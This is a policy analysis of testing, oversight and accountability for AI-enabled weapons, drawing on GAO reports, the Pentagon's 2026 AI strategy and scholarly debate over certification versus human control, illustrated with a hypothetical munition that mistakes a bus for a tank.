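GAO's evidence mostly suggests that testing is not the main reason weapons arrive late, so doing less of it may not bring them sooner. *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, December 2025) explains that programmes often start with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in its tests. The tests then expose the problems, and people blame the testing for the delay. In June 2025 the Pentagon expected 79 major programmes to take an average of 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, up from ten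 years for a similar group in 2019, before it rewrote its rules to favour speed.

GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers from the start, test in short, repeated cycles, use digital twins (detailed computer models that engineers update to match the real product), and seek user feedback throughout. The Pentagon's policies for software and for urgent needs included some of these practices. Its policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, included very little of them.

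GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon and the services accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected a recommendation that the Navy require continuing input from users. All 13 were still open in March 2026, and some of the promised revisions aren't due until January 2028. A November 2025 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. GAO had finished its draft by then and didn't assess the memorandum's effect.

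### Ten AI projects

The most direct public evidence about AI programmes comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. The auditors asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included target recognition, surveillance and decision aids, so not all were weapons.

Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their project in operations, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four reported that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, six principles on matters including oversight, verification and monitoring that were set out in a 2021 memo. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it was fielded.

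Every one of these systems presumably carries some risk in a war, so the four officials who had found none may not have looked hard enough, and the six who had identified risks are not necessarily the worrying ones. Accounts differ slightly on the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the four officials had no requirements at all that matched the tenets, which is worse than having some that didn't. The three "don't know" answers are the most troubling for a weapon that learns from new data, because monitoring has to be designed in before the weapon is fielded.

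Ten projects is a very small sample of the 378 AI projects the Pentagon had reported by February 2026, and GAO warned that its results can't show how common these problems are. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know the monitoring plan. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it doesn't measure the effects of the AI strategy released in January 2026.

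Other findings don't depend on the sample. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. The council that is supposed to coordinate the work didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The tenets are only a memo, so ignoring them doesn't violate a binding instruction.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Pentagon, set up a Barrier Removal Board in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026. The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracts and refusals to share data. It also requires the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for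 choosing suppliers.

The strategy doesn't specify which requirements the board may waive. Its wording could cover Directive 3000.09 and the American legal weapons review, since both are matters of policy, although a waiver wouldn't release anyone from the law of war. The board can't waive the operational test office's statutory duties. The Senate bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, so the board couldn't waive those either.

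The 30-day target applies to general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover the munition's small classifier. It would matter for a planning agent that proposes where the munition should search. Testers could run thousands of planning problems through a new model in 30 days, since each needs only computer time. Judging which plans were acceptable would be slower because it requires experienced officers. If each plan takes an officer 20 minutes, ten officers working six hours a day could judge about 3,600 plans in 20 working days, provided they did nothing else.

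### For and against speed

The department argues that military AI is a race in which the side that learns faster wins, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a system does what its users intend. The war in Ukraine offers some support for this argument, since both sides change their drones and jammers within days. An old, thoroughly tested model can be more dangerous than a new one if the enemy has learned to fool it.

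Suppose the enemy's new decoys have raised the munition's wrong-selection rate from 1% of flights to 5%. Developers have an update that would restore the 1% rate, but it has a one-in-ten chance of containing a fault that would make the munition select wrongly in 10% of flights. Even untested, the update gives an expected rate of 1.9%, well below the present 5%. An army that spent months reviewing the update would cause more wrongful attacks than one that fielded it at once.

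But a few days of testing would be better than either. Thirty flights take three days and, if the update has the fault, would reveal at least one wrong selection about 96% of the time. A sound update would also show an error in about a quarter of such tests, so one failure should lead to more flights, not automatic rejection. The example supports cutting delays that produce no new evidence, such as months of waiting for a signature, but it doesn't support dropping the test.

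Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, similarly argue that many barriers should have been removed long ago, but that the Pentagon hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts. In May 2026 the Pentagon expanded the list of AI suppliers allowed on its most secret networks from one to eight, without expanding its evaluation staff to match. In a June memorandum, the president asked for reliable and controllable AI but didn't name an office to ensure it or provide money. Kane and Chaudhry also think that rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators stop using a system whose failures surprise them. They note that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects, which suggests that waiving requirements isn't enough to produce working systems.

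The department hasn't published figures on how many losses a month's delay causes or how many faults a month's testing prevents. Without them, its claim that slowness is the greater risk is a judgement, probably right for some systems and wrong for others. A program that summarises maintenance reports can go into use in a week and be corrected later, but a weapon's mistaken attack on a bus can't be undone.

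### When old evidence expires

Kane and Chaudhry call the traditional approach "test now, deploy forever" and consider it obsolete for models that keep changing. Neither they nor Wood and Hamilton offer a rule for what to retest, and the directive's phrase "substantially differ" leaves that decision to the reviewers.

An army could start from the assurance case, which lists each piece of evidence with its assumptions. A result expires when a change could plausibly have altered what the testers measured, and it stays expired until a new test shows that it still holds. For the munition, this would work as follows.

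| Change | Evidence that expires | Retest before use | Monitor in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the classifier | Error rates, and the operators' catch rate if the new mistakes look different | Stored images, then flights near civilian vehicles | Wrong selections per flight |
| The army adds a target type, such as lorries that carry missiles | Error rates for every vehicle, and the legal review | The same, with many ordinary lorries | Each selection of a lorry |
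| The army moves to a new theatre | Error rates, recognition distances and wind limits, and the legal review if the original one didn't cover such places | Local vehicles, terrain and weather | Objects selected per flight |
| Each operator gets a second munition | Catch rate and reaction time | Planted errors with two munitions | Abort orders that arrive late |
| The enemy introduces a new decoy or jammer | Any result that the decoy or jammer could change | Adversarial tests with a copy of it | Lost links and attacks on decoys |

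The last change is easy to miss because nobody has touched the munition. Changes in an AI agent's behaviour caused by its stored memory are also easy to miss. For such systems, an army should also set an expiry date and run a fixed set of test cases every month, even if nobody has reported a change.

Adding a new target type, such as missile-carrying lorries, means retraining the classifier, which can also change how it handles tanks and buses. The munition must also now identify targets that look like ordinary traffic rather than ones that look military. Moving to a new theatre may make most of the test record irrelevant even if the code doesn't change. In both cases the old flights should not count towards the new error rate, so testers need another 299 clean flights to show that it is below 1%. The proof that the munition stays inside its search area still holds, as long as the new theatre's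 winds and navigation errors stay within the limits that engineers assumed.

After a simple retraining, testers can save time by running the old and new classifiers on the same 100,000 stored images and examining only those on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 400 images, and the new classifier is right on 300 and the old one on the other 100. The new classifier then makes 200 fewer mistakes. But if 70 of its 100 new mistakes are fuel tankers labelled as tanks, the update has made the munition more dangerous on any road to a fuel depot, and the developers should fix it first. The comparison misses images that both classifiers mislabel in the same way.

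If the testers find nothing alarming in the comparison, they might give the old version's 299 clean flights half weight. Under the Bayesian method described earlier, they would then need about 149 new clean flights, which would take 15 days instead of 30. The half weight is a judgement, and someone outside the development team should make it. A commander who can't wait 15 days could use the update immediately in a narrower envelope, for example only over open country and with an operator confirming each attack.

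### What to watch for after fielding

Monitoring needs a threshold that the army sets before the first flight, because during a campaign there will always be a reason to keep using the munition. For example, the army could check the logs after every 50 flights and suspend the munition if it finds three or more wrong selections, the threshold set in the assurance case.

If the true rate is still the permitted 1%, the army has about a 13% chance of suspending the munition by mistake over ten batches. If the rate has risen to 10%, the army has an 89% chance of detecting the rise in the first 50 flights. A rise to 5% is harder to detect, with a 46% chance in the first batch and an 84% chance by the end of the third. By then the munition would have made seven or eight wrong selections on average. Even if operators stop nine in ten of them, the expected number of wrongful attacks is about 0.75.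 Monitoring therefore limits the damage from a mistake in testing but can't replace the tests.

The count also depends on someone establishing what each selected object was, which may take days or prove impossible. An analyst can spot some warning signs without that information. If the munition selected an average of three objects per flight in trials and now selects nine, either more tanks are present or it has started to mistake something else for tanks. The analyst can see the change the same evening and look at the pictures. Flights without usable records need a separate count, because one wrong selection in 50 flights is much weaker evidence of the error rate if 12 of the 50 sent nothing back.

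The person who reads the logs must be able to suspend the weapon without the approval of the commander who needs it. An independent test office could do this, but the American office would need enough staff to read the logs, and most of the fast programmes would first have to be added to its oversight list.

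## Who answers for a wrongful attack, and can certification replace human control?

Suppose the hypothetical munition has passed its tests and legal review, and a senior official has approved it for use over open country in clear weather. In its second week of service it destroys a bus and kills 14 passengers. A closed bridge had sent the bus down a farm track inside the search area, where the classifier labelled it a tank from 600 metres away. That was beyond the 540-metre minimum recognition distance, but the army had never corrected this minimum to include four seconds of video delay and pull-out time. The munition hit the bus half a second before the operator pressed the abort button, even though the operator responded to the alert in 12 seconds, as fast as the safety claim assumed.

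### What each person could answer for

Courts need proof of intent or knowledge to punish someone for a war crime or other international crime, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Nobody in this scenario meant to hit a bus, so a conviction for such a crime is unlikely. National law covers more conduct, because armies can usually punish people for neglecting a duty.

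| Who | What they could answer for | Likely defence | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Neglect of duty | Reacted as fast as the training required | A recording of the operator ignoring the alert |
| Commander | The decision to launch there | Stayed within the approved envelope and saw an empty track | A message about the closed bridge, or a warning that the munition confuses buses with tanks |
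| Tester | A false or careless report | Reported honestly what the flights showed | Raw data that the report left out |
| Approving official | Neglect of duty | Relied on the testers | A memo telling the official about the missing four seconds |
| Manufacturer | A defective design, or fraud | Built what the army ordered | Failed tests that the company hid |
| State | A breach of the law of war, and compensation | Made an honest mistake after reasonable precautions | Proof that the army skipped a feasible precaution |

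The commander faces the greatest risk of prosecution. Under command responsibility, commanders can be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. But a munition isn't a subordinate, and the operator has committed no crime, so prosecutors would have to rely on the commander's own decision to launch. Their case would be much stronger if the commander knew that the munition confused buses with tanks and that buses used the track. Even then, international courts have disagreed about whether knowingly taking such a risk counts as intent.

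Manufacturers are better protected, at least in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about that the government didn't. A company that knew about the missing four seconds and didn't tell the government could lose this defence. The passengers' families would face other obstacles, since American courts rarely hear claims from foreign victims of a wartime attack.

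The state is the easiest party to hold responsible for a wrongful attack, because nobody has to prove that a particular soldier was guilty. But victims' families usually can't bring the claim themselves and depend on their own government to do it.

### The responsibility gap

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that these defences can all succeed at once. Amoroso and Tamburrini imagine a weapon doing something that would be a war crime if a soldier had done it. The weapon can't stand trial. The commander can plead that nobody could have predicted the error, and the engineers, testers and reviewers can plead that they played a small part in a complicated system and couldn't test it for every battlefield. If all of them are telling the truth, a court can't convict anyone, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

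Autonomous weapons leave a smaller gap in criminal law than there first appears to be. A gunner who honestly mistakes a bus for a tank usually isn't guilty of a war crime, so using an autonomous munition instead doesn't usually prevent a conviction. It does make carelessness harder to prove, because several organisations contributed to the mistake over several years.

According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a conscientious commander uses an autonomous weapon only where they can tell that its attacks will be permissible, and that commanders who use it anywhere else are responsible for what happens. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a more exact test, under which a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur in those situations without the order.

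Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this test requires the commander to know which situations are relevantly similar. That may be easy in a desert without roads. In the bus case, the commander's picture of the area was accurate until the bridge closed, and the commander had no way to know it was then out of date. In such a case, either the commander takes the blame for bad luck or nobody does.

States could close part of the gap by agreeing to pay for all civilian harm from autonomous weapons, whoever was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that compensation can't replace criminal punishment, which condemns the act as well as repairing the damage. They cite the Nuremberg tribunal's view that people, not "abstract entities", commit international crimes, and that the law must therefore punish people. This is a good argument against relying on compensation alone, but not against paying it.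 The families of the 14 passengers would probably prefer receiving money and an explanation to receiving neither.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, thinks that whoever made the mistake can be held responsible. In DiNapoli's example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat within a small area, and it kills a civilian. If several men there wore blue hats, the commander's instructions were too broad. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, responsibility may lie with its designers and testers. If it could never tell the colours apart and nobody had told the commander, the fault may lie with whoever trained its operators. By this reasoning, the people who set the 540-metre limit should answer for the bus. DiNapoli admits that responsibility may be hard to determine in practice and that an investigation would need good records. Finding out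 who made the mistake also doesn't mean there is an offence to charge them with.

Even if the gap is real, it may not be a decisive reason to reject a weapon. Suppose gun crews would destroy ten buses a year by mistake, with someone clearly to blame in three cases, while munitions doing the same job would destroy four, with nobody to blame. An army that kept the gun crews for the sake of accountability would destroy six more buses a year. But fear of blame makes people careful. If nobody answered for the four buses, the engineers would have less reason to reduce the number, and it might rise.

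### The case for certification

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to meaningful human control in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Cummings begins with two attacks in which people had control and used it badly. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One investigation counted 130 contributing human errors. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners had used faulty maps and the reviewers missed the mistake. The pilot controlled the bomb's release but couldn't prevent the error, because the pilot had the wrong coordinates.

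Cummings wants two certifications. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. The weapon's makers and buyers would certify that it can identify and attack such targets better than people could in similar circumstances, and that it is protected against hacking. Cummings thinks a Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped buildings. In 2019 no weapon that used machine learning to find moving targets came close to meeting it, since vision software could misidentify even a bus lying on its side. Cummings would also end the American practice of indemnifying weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents.

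Testers could check whether the munition is "better than people" by giving it and ordinary crews the same 300 staged missions. Suppose the crews attacked six wrong vehicles and the munition none. If both were equally good, the chance that the crews would make all six errors would be only about 1.5%. If the crews made three errors and the munition none, the same chance would be about 12%, which is too high to justify a certificate. Armies would also learn how often their own crews attack the wrong vehicle.

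Certificates would have to expire, like any other test evidence. Davidovic and Regan (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, want testing to continue throughout a weapon's life and to compare the weapon with the alternatives, including a person doing the same task. They think armies may have to accept some risk of failure and concentrate on making weapons fail harmlessly, because nobody can anticipate all the conditions of use.

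Davidovic and Regan favour fielding a weapon in stages, much as hospitals give junior doctors less supervision as they gain experience. For its first 300 combat flights, the munition might need an operator's approval for every attack. If it recorded its own choice before the operator responded, the army could measure the machine's error rate separately from the crew's. After that, it might attack with a supervisor watching, and only later without a data link. The early flights would be better evidence than any range trial, but they wouldn't show how reliable the munition would be unsupervised, because an enemy has more reason to build decoys once no person is checking the targets.

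Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that limits set before launch can amount to meaningful human control, even if nobody can watch or recall the weapon afterwards. Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its commander can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still deployed. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks. If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. In Wood's view, both controlled their weapon without fully controlling the outcome.

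Wood thinks that software that recommends targets can weaken control more than an autonomous weapon does. People may come to defer to its recommendations even though they still formally make every decision, whereas someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to think about the whole attack in advance.

Wood assumes that users act in good faith, that the weapon doesn't learn in the field, and that commanders understand its limitations. The last assumption matters most in the bus case. The commander could have avoided roads if the test report had warned about buses. Without the warning, the commander could set limits but couldn't know which ones were needed. Control before launch therefore depends on how good the testers' information is.

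### The case for control at the time of attack

Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to keep three roles in every attack: catching the machine's mistakes, answering for what happens, and making the moral decision to use force. They adapt a scale of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
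3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

They would require one of the top two levels by default. States could agree on exceptions, such as level 4 for purely defensive systems that shoot at incoming missiles. Level 3 might be enough for a planned attack on targets that people had already chosen. They would rule out level 5 unless the area and time were so small that the operator was really making the choice. The hypothetical munition works at level 4, but it is an offensive weapon that searches for half an hour, so it would need an exception unlike any they suggest. They note that the rules proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contain no default this strict.

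They attribute to the Dutch government the view that limits set beforehand can be relied on. Their main objection is that a battlefield changes after launch. A bus travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can cross the munition's ten-kilometre square in ten minutes, so checking the roads just before launch tells the commander very little about what will be on them in the last 20 minutes of the search.

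An earlier version of Britain's Brimstone missile always found its own targets within an area. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, this was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

Campaigners have proposed similar requirements, and DiNapoli collects some of them. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wants a commander to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to think about the target, and a quick way to call off the attack. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, wants timely human judgement and a chance to intervene. Human Rights Watch, which Wood quotes, wants people to control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Wood objects that such a rule would forbid missile defences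 that armed forces have used for decades. This is a fair objection to a rule without exceptions, but it doesn't apply to Amoroso and Tamburrini's version.

DiNapoli uses the campaigners' phrase but rejects their requirement that a person have a chance to intervene, because it would conflict with what many states already do. DiNapoli considers control generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes. People can do this by designing and testing the weapon, operating it, or supervising it, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. This position is closer to Wood's than to the ICRC's. DiNapoli does not say how much extra testing would make up for removing the operator, which an army would need to know.

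### Which objections could better test results answer?

Test results could answer the objection that machines attack the wrong object more often than people do. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise a subtler objection, that a machine with a better average could still make disastrous mistakes that any person would have noticed. Testers can check this too, by running the same missions with and without a supervisor. Suppose a munition alone makes four wrong attacks in 1,000 missions. If a supervisor reduces them to one, the objection is sound for that munition. If there are still four, the supervisor isn't providing the protection that the objection depends on.

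In a harder example from DiNapoli, an autonomous drone follows a group of fighters through a city and attacks as soon as the law allows, killing several civilians. One block further on, there would have been no civilians nearby. DiNapoli suggests that a person might have waited. But engineers could program the drone to wait when its forecast shows fewer civilians ahead, and testers could measure whether human crews do wait. The example therefore seems to support a better drone or stricter orders as much as a human operator.

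Test data can't settle the objection about legal judgement. The ICRC's Kathleen Lawand has said that it is people who apply the law and have to respect it. If the law requires a person to judge each attack as it happens, using a munition that made no mistakes would still break it. Wood replies that no rule requires a weapon to reason about the law, and that an "attack" can legally be a larger operation, which a commander can judge as a whole before launch. So the dispute is about when a person has to make the judgement and how much one judgement can cover, which states could settle by treaty.

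No error rate, however low, could answer the objection that autonomous weapons violate human dignity either. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, argues that when a machine selects a human target, nobody decides whether that person should live or die, and that this is deeply disrespectful. Burri replies that a machine is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Wood would say that someone did decide, when they set the target and the area.

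The dignity argument is strongest against weapons that target individual soldiers, because a person could have looked at the soldier and decided to show mercy. It is weaker against a munition that targets tanks, though tanks have crews, and weaker still against a gun that shoots down missiles. It also doesn't explain what was wrong with the attack on the bus, because a human gunner who made the same mistake wouldn't have decided that the passengers should die either.

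### Where each side is weakest

Certification depends on tests that resemble war, and Cummings concedes that engineers didn't know how to test vision software for its possible errors. The testers could have flown the munition on 299 error-free missions near cars, lorries and tractors and certified it in good faith, yet never shown it a bus from that angle. More testing reduces the risk of such surprises, but a certificate can't list situations that nobody thought of.

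The other half of Cummings's proposal, certifying the target, also has problems. Cummings writes that people make mistakes at this level but that "the line of accountability is quite clear". The strike on the school in Minab gives reason to doubt that accountability is so clear. Tomahawks were reportedly fired at a fixed building that people had chosen, the case Cummings considers safest, yet the Pentagon still had not published its inquiry eight months later.

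Control at the time of attack requires a person who can exercise it. Experiments on operators give some reason to doubt that people can, and Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves warn that faster weapons could leave "only the illusion of meaningful human control". The person may then take the blame for a design fault. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

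DiNapoli's example is the American destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. In its first report, the Navy blamed the crew for complacency and poor knowledge of their equipment, and it charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. American transport safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the crew was using, other stations on the bridge could take over the steering, and the sailors lost track of which station had control. According to a ProPublica investigation that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or installing the system had faced any known consequences.

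The same thing could easily happen to the munition's operator. A short report might accurately read "operator failed to abort in time". The abort button satisfied the design standard, but it also made it possible to blame the operator. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the human to be an "accountability attractor", but holding the operator accountable is fair only if they had the time and information to prevent the attack. Otherwise, the army punishes the operator and keeps the 540-metre limit, so the munition could destroy another bus in the same way.

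### What accountability needs in practice

Investigators can clear the operator only if someone recorded the times. Measured from the moment the sensors detected the bus, a useful log would look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The sensors detect the bus from 600 metres |
| 1.5 s | The classifier labels it a tank |
| 3.5 s | The alert appears on the operator's screen |
| 13.0 s | The last moment at which an abort order could work |
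| 15.0 s | Impact |
| 15.5 s | The operator presses abort |

The log should show that the operator had 9.5 seconds and needed 12, and it should also contain the picture, the software version, the approved area and the commander's instructions. The explosion destroys the munition's memory, so the munition has to transmit the record during the flight, and a jammer could block the transmission. The ground station should keep a separate copy of everything it sent and received.

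The log points to the 540-metre limit but doesn't show who accepted it. To establish that, one named official has to sign both the approval and a list of what the testers did not test. An entry such as "no buses seen from the side" would have warned the commander and made it much harder for the official to claim ignorance later.

*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025), which Britain's foreign ministry funded, proposes a database for each weapon. It would list every autonomous function, its known risks, what users must learn about its limits, and who is responsible for it from design to use. Everyone who works on the weapon would have a duty to take reasonable care, and after an accident investigators would look through the weapon's whole history to find who had failed in that duty. A separate public database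 would describe the risks of common functions such as facial recognition.

This approach would have helped after the McCain collision, because it covers designers as well as crews. But it is only a proposal, and the database for each weapon would probably be secret, so outsiders would have to trust the people who kept it. Also, if 200 people each had a small share of the duty, none might have failed badly enough to answer for the result. Naming one official for each major decision would reduce that risk.

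The investigators shouldn't work for the commander, the test organisation or the manufacturer. Under the international rules for air accidents, safety investigators look only for causes, partly so that witnesses will speak freely, and courts deal with blame separately. Conn and colleagues take civil aviation as their model, but describe its investigations as finding both the technical failures and the people responsible. An army would need separate inquiries into causes and blame. If the engineer who forgot the four seconds expects to go to prison for admitting it, the army may never learn why the limit was wrong.

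In June 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would turn some of this into American law. It would require the Pentagon to name a "designated commander" for each engagement or class of engagements involving a weapon that uses AI to recommend or attack targets. That officer would be accountable however much the AI had contributed. The weapons would have to record target data, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for a later review. The Pentagon's operational test office would keep a central record of incidents, and all the weapons would need realistic testing, whichever purchasing route the Pentagon used. An uncrewed weapon that lost its link could attack only targets an operator had already selected, so a munition would have to stop searching for new targets as soon as an enemy jammed it.

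The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. This could be a general far from the fighting. If the general's forces launched 200 munitions a day and each launch took five minutes to consider, the general would need almost 17 hours a day. The phrase "class of engagements" allows a general to approve many attacks at once, but then the accountable person may know nothing about the farm track or the bridge. Still, a general is a better choice than the operator, because a general can refuse to use the munition until someone corrects the 540-metre limit.

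The bill contains no new criminal offence or penalty, so a prosecutor would still have to prove intent or knowledge to convict the general of a war crime. It also doesn't change the manufacturers' legal protection. Operational tests could check whether operators have enough time to use their judgement, but the bill wouldn't require this. Software that only identifies possible targets would need testing but would be exempt from the record-keeping rules. If such a program wrongly listed a school as a barracks, investigators might have no record of how that happened, even if they had a general's name.
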